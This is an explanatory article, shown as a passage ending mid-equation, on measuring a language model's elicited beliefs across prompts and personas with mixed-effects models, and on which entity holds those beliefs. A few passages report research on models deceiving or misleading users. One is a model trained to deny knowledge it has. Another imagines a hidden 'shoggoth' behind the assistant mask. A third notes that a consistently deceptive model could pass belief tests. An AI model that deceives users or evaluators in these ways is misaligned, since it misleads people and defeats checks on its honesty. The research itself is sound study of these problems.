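# Estimating a language model's beliefs across prompts and personas with mixed-effects and hierarchical models

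## Why one prompt cannot show what a model believes

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People ask them factual questions and questions on which informed people disagree, and researchers study the answers to find out what a model treats as true. They want to estimate the model's *elicited belief*, meaning the degree of belief in a claim inferred from its answers, whether or not a model believes anything in the way a person does. But the same model may agree with a claim in one phrasing and reject it in another, or agree when told to speak as an employer and disagree when told to speak as a trade unionist. Mixed-effects and hierarchical models, two names for largely the same family of statistical models, estimate both the average answer and the variation around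 it, with a separate term for each source of variation.

### Prompt, persona and chance

A *prompt* is the text that someone gives a model to respond to. It usually contains a question and some instructions on how to answer, and it may also describe who is answering, such as "You own a small restaurant". That character is a *persona*. A chatbot with no assigned character still speaks as the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be, so the default assistant is also a persona. In a survey of people, the questionnaire is separate from the respondent, but as Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unsampled Truth*, the same prompt text both creates the respondent and contains the question.

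*Context* is the wider term for everything the model reads before it answers, including earlier conversation. Earlier conversation can change a model's answers a great deal. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, asking the same questions before and after. They recorded a 54.7% shift in stated beliefs for OpenAI's GPT-5.

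A model's answer depends partly on chance. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete. If the probability of "yes" in some context is 0.58 and that of "no" is 0.42, someone who asks once sees only one of the two words, and has a 42% chance of seeing the less likely one. Geng and colleagues treat a stated belief as a response *y* to a question *x*, sampled from a distribution p(*y* | *x*), which becomes p(*y* | *x*, *c*) once the model has read some earlier text *c*. A different persona or phrasing gives a different distribution, so a single answer is one draw from just one of them.

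A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. At zero, the software always takes the most likely word, which should remove chance and nearly does in practice. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated identical questions at temperature zero in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. Between 0.2% and 4.9% of pairs of answers still differed in whether they were correct, because the computing systems that run the models are not perfectly deterministic.

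### One claim, nine contexts

"Raising a city's minimum wage reduces employment there" is a useful claim to test a model on, because economists have debated closely related claims for decades. Neumark and Wascher (1992), in *Employment Effects of Minimum and Subminimum Wages*, compared American states rather than cities from 1973 to 1989 and estimated that a 10% rise in the minimum wage lowers teenage employment by 1–2%. *An Evaluation of Recent Evidence on the Employment Effects* reanalysed the same data, found no support for that conclusion, and traced the result to a mistake in how the original study had defined school enrolment. A model has presumably been trained on arguments from both sides, and researchers have no settled answer to grade it against.

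Imagine that a researcher puts the claim to one model in three wordings:

- A: "Does raising a city's minimum wage reduce employment there?"
- B: "Raising a city's minimum wage reduces employment there. Do you agree?"
- C: "When a city raises its minimum wage, does employment there fall as a result?"

The researcher combines each wording with each of three personas (a *crossed design*) and collects 100 answers for each combination. A fresh answer from the same model in an identical context is a *repeat*. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers. All the figures are invented.

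| Persona | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 40 | 58 | 22 | 40 |
| Union organiser | 20 | 23 | 17 | 20 |
| Restaurant owner | 75 | 78 | 72 | 75 |
| Average | 45 | 53 | 37 | 45 |

Over all nine contexts, the model answers "yes" 45% of the time. Its answers vary more between personas than between wordings. The restaurant owner's average is 55 points above the union organiser's, while the average for wording B is 16 points above that for C. That 16-point difference is an average across personas, and going from C to B adds 36 points for the default assistant but only 6 for each of the other two. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the wording depends on the persona. Perhaps an instruction to be a restaurant owner largely determines the answer, while the default assistant has no such instruction, so its answer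 depends more on cues in the question.

A researcher who uses only one prompt, the default assistant with wording B, finds 58% and reports that the model leans towards accepting the claim. A colleague who used wording C finds 22% and reports the opposite. Both calculated correctly, and collecting a thousand answers each would not resolve their disagreement, because it would only make each estimate more precise for its own wording.

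Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the same problem with simulated scores, in which language models grade English learners' written requests. Repeats of one prompt on one model had a median agreement of .93, where 1 is complete agreement. A coefficient that also counts the choice of prompt and model as possible sources of error was .74 for a single score. Any effect specific to one prompt recurs in every repeat of that prompt, so it looks like consistency.

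Real models also show this pattern. Faghih and colleagues asked four models questions with known answers, phrasing each question in seven equivalent ways and repeating each phrasing five times. On one test of truthfulness, two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the phrasing was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. This shows that rewording adds variation beyond the random differences between repeats. The size of the effect may be different for a disputed claim, such as one about wages, because the test measured factual accuracy.

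To separate the sources of variation in a model's answers, a study has to vary each one separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures chance variation by asking a model each survey question ten times in the same wording, and measures sensitivity to the prompt by asking it in thirty variants at temperature zero. Schwager and colleagues cross five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the question and the symbols that label the answer options. This lets them compare the effect of changing the persona with the effect of rewording its description.

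### Putting numbers on the spread

*Variance*, the usual measure of how spread out numbers are, is their average squared distance from the mean. The three persona averages lie 5 below, 25 below and 30 above the overall mean of 45. The squares of these distances are 25, 625 and 900, which average about 517. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 23 points, and is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the table.

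The researcher may be interested in these three characters themselves, or may be using them to represent a much larger set of personas that would have served equally well. In the second case, each of the distances −5, −25 and +30 is a *random effect*, meaning one persona's deviation treated as a draw from a distribution whose spread the researcher wants to estimate. This keeps the number of parameters small. In an example from the textbook chapter *Mixed and Hierarchical Models*, a random-effects model of average incomes in some 3,200 American counties needs only three parameters: the overall mean, the variance between counties and the variance within them.

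The variance of that distribution is a *variance component*, the part of the total variance due to one source. Three personas drawn from many tend to understate the spread of the whole group, so the analyst divides the sum of squared deviations by two instead of three, which gives 775. Interaction and chance would make persona averages differ a little even if personas had no consistent effect, so the analyst subtracts an allowance for that, 25 in this table, which leaves 750. The same method, which *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes for people taking several forms of a test, gives 39 for wordings and 75 for what persona and wording leave unexplained. About 19 of that 75 is due to chance, since a yes-rate based on 100 answers still varies by four or five points from sample to sample. The other 56 or so is the interaction.

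The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the variance due to differences between groups divided by the total variance. For the yes-rates in the table, with personas as the groups, it is 750 / (750 + 39 + 75), or 0.87. This is also the expected correlation between two yes-rates from the same persona in different wordings. The ICC depends on which sources of variance the total includes. Single answers vary far more than rates based on a hundred answers, because each is only a yes or a no. In these nine contexts, that extra variation adds roughly 1,880 to the total, which lowers the ICC for single answers to about 0.27 even though the variance between personas is still 750.

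Percentages stop at 0 and 100, so adding the restaurant owner's 30 points to a wording that already draws 80% "yes" would give an impossible 110%. Analysts therefore usually work with the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which has no limit in either direction. A yes-rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 75% (odds of three to one) has 1.10, and 20% has −1.39. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing tests of AI systems, uses the logit for yes-or-no outcomes. Effects can look unequal in percentages only because some of them are near a limit, so the change of scale also serves as a check on the interaction. The effects in the table are still unequal on the logit scale, where moving from wording C to wording B adds 1.59 for the default assistant, 0.38 for the organiser and 0.32 for the owner.

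### Where the tools come from

Psychologists used this mathematics to study test scores before anyone applied it to language models. They had long treated measurement error as a single quantity. According to Shavelson and Webb, *generalizability theory* arose because that was too crude: a person's score depends on which form of the test they took, on what day and with which examiner. Most researchers date the theory to a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and three co-authors, though Brennan and Liao (2020) note in *Generalizability Theory References* that most of the work behind it was done in the 1960s. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), for example, had already treated measurements that vary in two respects at once in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*. The theory starts from the idea that an observed score is "only one of many scores that might serve the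 same purpose". It aims to estimate the person's average over all the acceptable scores, called the *universe score*. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each saw the same twenty survivors of a disaster and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance component of 1.84. The interaction between survivor and interviewer, which reflects how much the differences between survivors changed with the interviewer, was nearly as large, at 1.82.

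Researchers in psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language, had always treated their participants as a sample of people, but they treated the twenty or so words in an experiment as if no others existed. Herbert Clark criticized this in 1973. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) retells his example, in which two researchers test the same hypothesis with different words and reach contradictory results, both statistically significant. Clark's own remedy was a workaround. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) showed how to fit one model with random effects for both participants and words, using free software. Its teaching example has the same layout as the table above, with three participants who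 each respond to three words. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains what goes wrong without such random effects, using a trial of two cat foods. The trial measures 56 meals, but the same seven cats ate them all, so it provides less evidence about cats in general than 56 meals eaten by different cats would. In the same way, 900 answers from three personas are weak evidence about personas in general.

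Economists met this problem in *panel data*, records that follow the same people, firms or regions over time. Both sides of the minimum-wage dispute above were arguing over panel data, with states as the units. Dupont-Kieffer and Pirotte (2011) trace the field's early years to papers by Yair Mundlak in 1961 and by Pietro Balestra and Marc Nerlove in 1966, and say its central problem is lasting differences between individuals that the data do not record. An economist can treat those differences as random effects, or can give every unit its own intercept and assume nothing about how the intercepts are distributed. Economists call the second method *fixed effects*, and according to Bellemare and Millimet (2025), in *Retrospectives*, it "won the day" in applied work. The term has a different meaning in a mixed model, where a fixed effect is a coefficient estimated for its own sake, such as the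 overall average.

### Two questions

A researcher with a table like the one above wants to estimate the average belief over a stated population of contexts, and how much of the spread around it comes from personas, from wordings and from chance. The researcher has to decide beforehand which contexts belong to that population, because that determines whose belief the average describes. The researcher also wants to know whether the result is one belief or many. Suppose a second model answered "yes" 45% of the time in each of the nine contexts. Its average would equal the first model's, and it would be reasonable to say that it has a single, rather undecided view of the minimum wage. The first model's 45% combines a restaurant owner at 75%, a union organiser at 20% and an assistant whose answer depends on how the question is worded.

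## Deciding whose belief to estimate

The first model's yes-rates on the minimum-wage claim range from 17% to 78% across the nine contexts. This spread could come from one inconsistent believer or from several believers who disagree. A researcher needs a view on this before choosing an *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Philosophers call this the individuation problem, the question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that the problem arises even for someone who thinks a model's mental states are only a useful fiction. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether a model really believes anything, but he still has to decide what has the quasi-beliefs.

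### Weights, conversations and threads

Saying that "GPT-5 believes" something attributes the belief to the model itself. In practice that means its *weights*, the numbers learned in training and shared by every conversation. Beckmann and Butlin summarise Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting the weights as the holder of the belief: they are an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, they stay the same while a conversation develops, and they produce very different behaviour in different contexts.

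Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also reject it in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They start from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. No single set of beliefs predicts the behaviour of the weights well enough. Someone who assumed that the first model believes minimum wages reduce employment would predict the restaurant owner's answers well but the union organiser's badly.

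A particular piece of hardware is a worse candidate because providers often send successive messages in one conversation to different data centres, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once. Goldstein and Lederman therefore attribute beliefs to the *virtual instance*, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. They expect an instance to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals in its prompt.

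Sometimes a provider switches models partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length, so the conversation contains two virtual instances. Chalmers prefers to identify the believer with the *thread*, the chain of successive instances that carry on the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an online essay on his argument, compares the thread to the shopping cart on a retailer's website. Many machines implement the cart, but each customer still has one cart that keeps its contents.

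### Does anything persist through a conversation?

Jonathan Birch thinks that none of these candidates works. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his argument that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, so ten exchanges might involve ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Only the transcript passes from one step to the next, and Birch considers that far too little to connect the mental states of a single lasting mind. He calls users' sense of a companion on the other side a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

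Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward much more than the transcript. As it processes each word or word fragment, it stores lists of numbers that link that step to later ones. By their count, Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 of these links when it predicts the 101st fragment, and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of what the links carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the new line, although the transcript had not mentioned a rabbit. That representation shaped the words that followed.

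If the conversation moves to another server running the same model, that server recomputes nearly identical numbers from the transcript. A different model would compute different numbers and might choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching to a different model results in a different mind, which favours the virtual instance over Chalmers's thread.

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch. They think a character exists in the exchange between user and model, so it doesn't matter how many machines produce the model's side. They borrow Daniel Dennett's test, on which mental states are real if attributing them predicts behaviour more efficiently than a physical description would. They contrast chatbot characters with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users who predict that a chatbot will refuse a request can check whether it does,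 but two castaways who separately predicted what Wilson would do next would have no reason to agree, because nothing the ball does would show either of them to be wrong.

This argument is for plausibility, and it depends on accepting interpretationism. Keeling and Street also concede that if a user types "You are a pirate" and gets pirate clichés, the instruction and the model's tendency to predict text may explain the answers as well as any pirate beliefs would. The same concern applies to persona prompts such as "You own a small restaurant", which is hardly more detailed.

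Birch's objection matters little for the minimum-wage table, because each of the 900 answers came from its own short conversation, and he allows that a model might have momentary mental states. It matters more for studies like that of Geng and colleagues, who compared models' answers before and after a debate. If nothing persists through the debate, the shift they measured is still the same size, but it is a difference between two sets of answers and not a change in anyone's beliefs.

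### Personas as believers

A conversation can also contain more than one character. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments by Lu and colleagues (2026), who had three models play 275 characters and recorded the internal activity for each. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant, with teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. In one conversation, questions about the model's own experience gradually moved Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant's end, until it claimed to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin call this character Aura. In a conversation where Aura had emerged, they shifted the stored numbers for the model's earlier turns about 15% back towards the assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a "language model".

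Beckmann and Butlin draw two more candidates from this evidence. One is the persona within a conversation, so that when the assistant gives way to Aura, one mind replaces another. A weakness of this view is that Aura starts with access to everything the assistant had represented earlier in the conversation. The other candidate is the persona across conversations, so that Aura is one mind wherever it appears in the same model. Two users could then tell Aura incompatible things about recent events, and a single mind would believe both a claim and its negation. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a person can also believe different things at different times because of different experiences. This causes no difficulty for estimation, since a persona's belief can have an average and a spread across conversations.

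Beckmann and Butlin would probably not count the restaurant owner as a persona. They reserve that word for stable profiles that a model tends to settle into, such as the assistant, and call shallower performances roles. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) give some support for this distinction in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They compared models' behaviour with their internal representations of truth, and found that prompting a model to play a character changed its behaviour but barely changed the representations. Training that made a model broadly malicious did partly change them. However, Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) in which the internal marker of true and false did depend on the persona. Perhaps a long conversation changes a model more deeply than a one-line instruction does. Until that is clearer, it is safest to read the owner's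 75% as a measurement of how the model portrays restaurant owners.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, proposes an account of where the default assistant comes from. On this account, a model first learns to predict text, much of it by or about people, so it has to learn to simulate them. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job that Linda is applying for, it has to keep track of what David wants. Later training on dialogues refines one character, which the paper calls the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly interact with that character.

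If this is right, the question "What does the model believe about the minimum wage?" is ambiguous. It could be about the Assistant or the underlying network, just as a question about a novel could be about a character or the author. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to discuss the Assistant's beliefs, as one would discuss David's, but they are wary of attributing beliefs to the network. They also show why an answer may not reveal whether the character or the author is responsible for it. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the correct temperature.

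It is unclear how complete the account is. One extreme view is that the network resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. The opposite view is that it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. An intermediate view is that the network contains a router, a simple learned mechanism that chooses which persona answers.

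Removing the usual chat formatting is one way to look for the network's own opinion, but it doesn't always remove the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an unformatted request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as a fragment of a data file and continued the file, which is evidence against a hidden agent with consistent goals. In another test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message about a coin flip, where heads meant an easy probability problem for the Assistant and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the same model before its later training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

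An average over many personas reflects the range of characters the network can produce and how the researcher chose among them, so it doesn't reveal the network's own opinion either. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes the model as a simulator that generates a set of characters "in superposition". On that view, the natural thing to estimate is the whole distribution of answers rather than a single number.

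### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what a state inside a model would have to be like to count as a belief. They propose four criteria, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it is logically consistent, and stays the same when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning.
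- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- *Use*: it guides what the model does.

Variation across wordings, such as the default assistant's swing from 22% to 58%, counts directly against coherence. Whether variation across personas does too depends on who is taken to hold the belief. If the belief is attributed to the weights, answering 75% as an owner and 20% as an organiser is incoherent. If each persona has its own belief, the owner and the organiser disagree, but each is fairly coherent, since neither moves by more than six points between wordings.

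Variation across personas is less of a problem for the other criteria. Uniformity concerns consistency across subject matter, although a marker of truth that reversed with the persona would raise a similar problem. Use can be satisfied despite a great deal of variation, provided that the belief in each context guides behaviour in that context. Accuracy can't be tested on the minimum-wage claim, and Herrmann and Levinstein exclude most disputed claims in economics from such tests for that reason.

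Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the criteria to the internal activity of several models. In the large models, they found strong evidence of accuracy, and changing the activity reliably changed behaviour, as the use criterion requires. Coherence was only moderate. They found uniformity when they trained their measuring tool on varied data.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, and recommend examining its internals. Interpretationists such as Goldstein and Lederman would accept behaviour as sufficient. An elicited belief comes only from the model's answers, so it is closer to the interpretationist view, and a researcher who uses one should not present it as proof of an internal state.

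### One table, several estimands

A researcher can calculate a quantity for each candidate believer. A *context-level belief* is the belief elicited in one context, and a *population-level belief* is the average of these beliefs over a stated population of contexts. The figures below all come from the 900 invented answers about the minimum wage.

| Who holds the belief | What to estimate | Result |
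|---|---|---|
| The weights | Population-level belief, here with equal weight on all nine contexts | 45% |
| No single holder, only a range of characters | The whole distribution: the mean and the spread from each source | Mean 45%; standard deviations of 27 points for personas, 6 for wordings and 7 for their interaction |
| One conversation | Context-level belief, given the exact text so far | 58% (default assistant, wording B) |
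| A thread | The same, allowing for any change of model | 58%, as only one model took part |
| A persona within a conversation | Context-level belief while that persona is speaking | 78% (restaurant owner, wording B) |
| A persona across conversations | That persona's average over wordings | 75% (owner) or 20% (organiser) |
| The Assistant | The default assistant's average over wordings | 40% |

These results are consistent because each estimates a different quantity. The 45% is an average that gives each persona a third of the weight, and no single persona or context has that yes-rate. If the default assistant produced 90% of the answers that people read, and the other two personas 5% each, the average would be about 41%. The choice of whose belief to estimate affects the result only when yes-rates differ between contexts. For the second model, which answered "yes" 45% of the time in every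 context, every percentage in the table would be 45 and every standard deviation zero.

If each conversation has its own believer, 100 repeats of one prompt involve 100 believers. They are identical until the software draws the first word, so 58% can describe the tendency they all share. If the model reasons before answering, the believers diverge before the answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that differences between passages of reasoning accounted for about half the variance in the probabilities a model stated for a given case. To estimate the belief in one such conversation, a researcher has to save the transcript with its reasoning and ask repeatedly from that point.

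### Choosing for a purpose

A researcher doesn't have to settle the philosophy first, since the purpose of a study usually narrows the choice.

Someone auditing a deployed assistant wants to know what its users will read, so the estimand is the default assistant's belief under the operator's real instructions, averaged over the ways users ask. In the example, this is 40%. The 45% figure would be misleading because it gives two-thirds of the weight to characters that most users never encounter. The auditor should also report the spread over wordings, since one user may see mostly "yes" and another mostly "no". If users can assign characters to the assistant, or if long conversations tend to change its persona, the population should include those contexts too.

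A study of role-play needs to estimate each persona's own belief and the differences between personas, which here are 55 points between owner and organiser and 35 between owner and default assistant. If the study is about personas in general and these three are only a sample, it needs to estimate the whole distribution of beliefs across personas. An average over all personas would hide the differences being studied.

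A test of honesty has to compare what a speaker says with what the same speaker believes. Suppose that a restaurant lobby deploys the assistant with instructions to win support for its campaign, and the yes-rate rises to 90%. The right comparison is the default assistant's yes-rate for the same wording without those instructions. The owner's 75% is not evidence of lying, because the assistant is playing a role. The minimum wage is a poor topic for this test because the assistant already says "yes" to wording B 58% of the time, so one more "yes" under pressure is weak evidence of lying. A claim that the assistant almost always rejects in neutral contexts would work much better.

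The persona answering may change without notice. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial is sincere. The user gets the same false impression either way, but only Alice would be saying something she believes to be false. A follow-up question about an event in 2023 might distinguish the two cases, as long as Bob is still the one answering, because Alice would know about the event and Bob wouldn't.

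## Asking in ways that measure a belief

An estimand such as the default assistant's average over wordings does not specify what kind of answer to collect. The minimum-wage example used yes-or-no questions. A researcher could instead ask for a probability, offer a scale of agreement or propose a bet, but each of these formats also measures something besides belief.

| Format | Example | What else affects the answer |
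|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that raising a city's minimum wage reduces employment there?" | Favourite numbers; readiness to stand by an answer |
| Yes or no | "Does raising a city's minimum wage reduce employment there?" | A lean towards one answer; how sure the model has to be before it switches to "yes" |
| Agreement scale | The claim, with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | A habit of agreeing; a preference for one end of the scale or one label |
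| Bet or decision | "You win a point if the claim is true and lose a point if it is false. Do you accept?" | Attitude to risk; what the model assumes is at stake |

A model may also refuse to answer, whatever the format.

### Yes-rates and stated probabilities

The default assistant answered "yes" to wording B 58% of the time, but its probability for the claim may not be 58%. A model with a probability just above 50% could answer "yes" every time, because "yes" is more likely to be correct than "no". The yes-rate depends both on the strength of the belief and on how sharply the answers switch from "no" to "yes" as the belief gets stronger.

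Asking for a number avoids that problem but creates others. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer factual questions and rate their confidence in each answer. In a separate step, the model decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". If confidence ratings are estimates of correctness, they should predict this decision about as well as they predict whether the answer is right. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, ratings on a ten-step scale predicted the decision clearly better than they predicted correctness. Kumaran compared the chance that a randomly chosen shown answer had a higher rating than a withheld one with the chance that a correct answer had a higher rating than a wrong one. The median gap was 0.13, compared with 0.018 for confidence calculated from the probabilities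 the model gave to the answer options. Ratings may also vary too little to analyse. In one test, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 on more than 98% of the questions.

Likelihood words such as "unlikely" don't solve this, because the researcher then has to find out which number the model attaches to each word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) treats finding those numbers as a separate research question. It also cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found that a model's stated confidence is less reliable than the confidence implied by its word probabilities, and more often too high.

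### Habits of answering

People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, which is called *acquiescence*. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it with questions about legal texts. He first offered a choice between two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Then he turned the first option into a yes-or-no question, and in further versions asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with it. GPT-4o chose the first option for 63% of the English questions, but accepted it only 37% of the time when asked the same questions in yes-or-no form.

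Braun concluded that in English, models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. His counts fit other explanations at least as well. Perhaps the models tended to reject whatever the question proposed, or misread "disagree". In the "Do you disagree?" version, "no" means accepting the first option, so a preference for "no" should have raised acceptance above the neutral version's 63%. But GPT-4o said "no" only 43% of the time, and the other four models also accepted the first option less often than in the neutral version. Whatever the cause, the format had a large effect on the answers. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

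A researcher can estimate such a habit by asking about the opposite claim as well. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write an answer as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

where *m* is the middle of the scale, *θ* is the trait, *b* is the bias towards one end and *ε* is noise. The sign *k* is +1 for a statement that expresses the trait and −1 for one that expresses its opposite. Belief in a claim can take the place of the trait. Suppose that a model gives 4 out of 5 to "Raising a city's minimum wage reduces employment there" and 3 to "Raising a city's minimum wage leaves employment there the same or higher". Half the difference, added to the midpoint of 3, puts the belief at 3.5. The average of the two answers is half a point above the midpoint, so the bias is 0.5. With the first statement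 alone, the researcher would have reported 4.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which about half the statements described having a trait and the rest described lacking it, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed with "I worry about things" tended to disagree with "I keep my cool", and the correlation between the two kinds of statement for that trait was −0.82. Among the models it was +0.68, because some chose high numbers throughout and others chose low ones. This bias toward high or low numbers, whatever the statement, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models that was due to either trait or bias, compared with 9–16% among people. Five models gave every statement the same number.

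The percentages would also be high if the models really had similar personalities, because the trait would then vary little relative to the bias. But the models' bias was also larger than the average person's in absolute terms. It was smaller in the ten proprietary models than in the open ones, most of which are small. The bias affected tasks that involved choosing between gambles at least as badly as it affected questionnaires.

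The labels and order of the options also affect a model's answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which LLaMA-30B chose option A 34.6% of the time and option D 15.8%, on questions whose right answers were spread evenly. The option's letter affected the choice more than its position did. Telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, so *GYROval* recommends asking again with the options swapped. For persona prompts, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The remedy was to reverse the scale for half the answers.

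The effects of option order can disappear in an overall average. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using one fixed order of options changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions when only the positions changed. A study of one disputed claim can't average out such switches over other questions.

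Didenko and colleagues found that twenty models kept much the same order on two scales of cultural values across roles and topics, although scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The order also held across two languages and two temperatures for the eleven models they tested this way. This is reassuring for ranking models, but it doesn't help determine whether one model's belief is nearer 40% or 60%.

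### Refusals

Refusals are common on sensitive questions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a rate near 30% for major models on standard psychological scales. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a model answers "yes" 30 times and "no" 10 times, and refuses 60 times. "Yes" makes up 75% of the answers but 30% of the attempts. Leaving out the refusals is safe only if the model would have answered "yes" 75% of the time in those attempts too, and nobody can check that directly. If the restaurant owner never refuses and the default assistant often does, comparing their answers means comparing all of the owner's attempts with only some of the assistant's.

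A model forced to choose from a set of options may give a different answer from the one it would write freely. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, cite evidence of this from a political questionnaire. They also warn against treating a middle option as a refusal, because people choose the middle for several reasons. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs a five-point agreement scale, which is easy to compare, with open-text answers, which are closer to how people use chatbots. A person or another model must then classify the text, which adds another source of error.

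### Bets and decisions

Economists often trust choices more than statements. Suppose a bet wins one point if a claim is true and loses one point if it is false. Anyone who cares only about the average payoff should accept the bet when they think the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. Someone who dislikes risk might decline at 55%, and an observer would wrongly infer that they thought the claim was probably false.

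Models show some of this caution. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five recent models nearly always took a gamble when it was worth more on average than a sure payment, and rarely when it was worth less. When the two were worth the same, most of the models tested took the gamble only 11–38% of the time. Attitude to risk therefore matters most near the break-even point. An even bet on a disputed claim is likely to be close to that point, so it is better to vary the odds and find where the model switches between refusing the bet and taking it.

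Experimenters can pay people for accurate forecasts, but it is hard to give a model a credible incentive. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore designed tests that make no assumption about the model's preferences. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision, in this case a medical diagnosis, in another, so that neither answer could influence the other.

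The first test is whether the stated probability contains all the model's information about the case. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model used information that its stated probability left out. All sixteen combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but to different degrees. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

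The second test is whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Only one combination clearly failed, and nine clearly passed. Yamin and colleagues describe passing both tests as closer to "failing to falsify" a reported belief than to proving it, since a model that deceived consistently could also pass. The first test can't be run on the minimum-wage claim because it requires the true answer. The second requires only probabilities and decisions, but it needs them for many claims.

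### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder put several formats into one statistical model. They assume that for each case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, a language model has a degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1. Nobody observes *z*, so it is a *latent variable*, which the analyst infers from the answers. For a yes-or-no decision in response to prompt *j*, the equation is

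logit Pr(yes) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*), with *β*ⱼ greater than 0.

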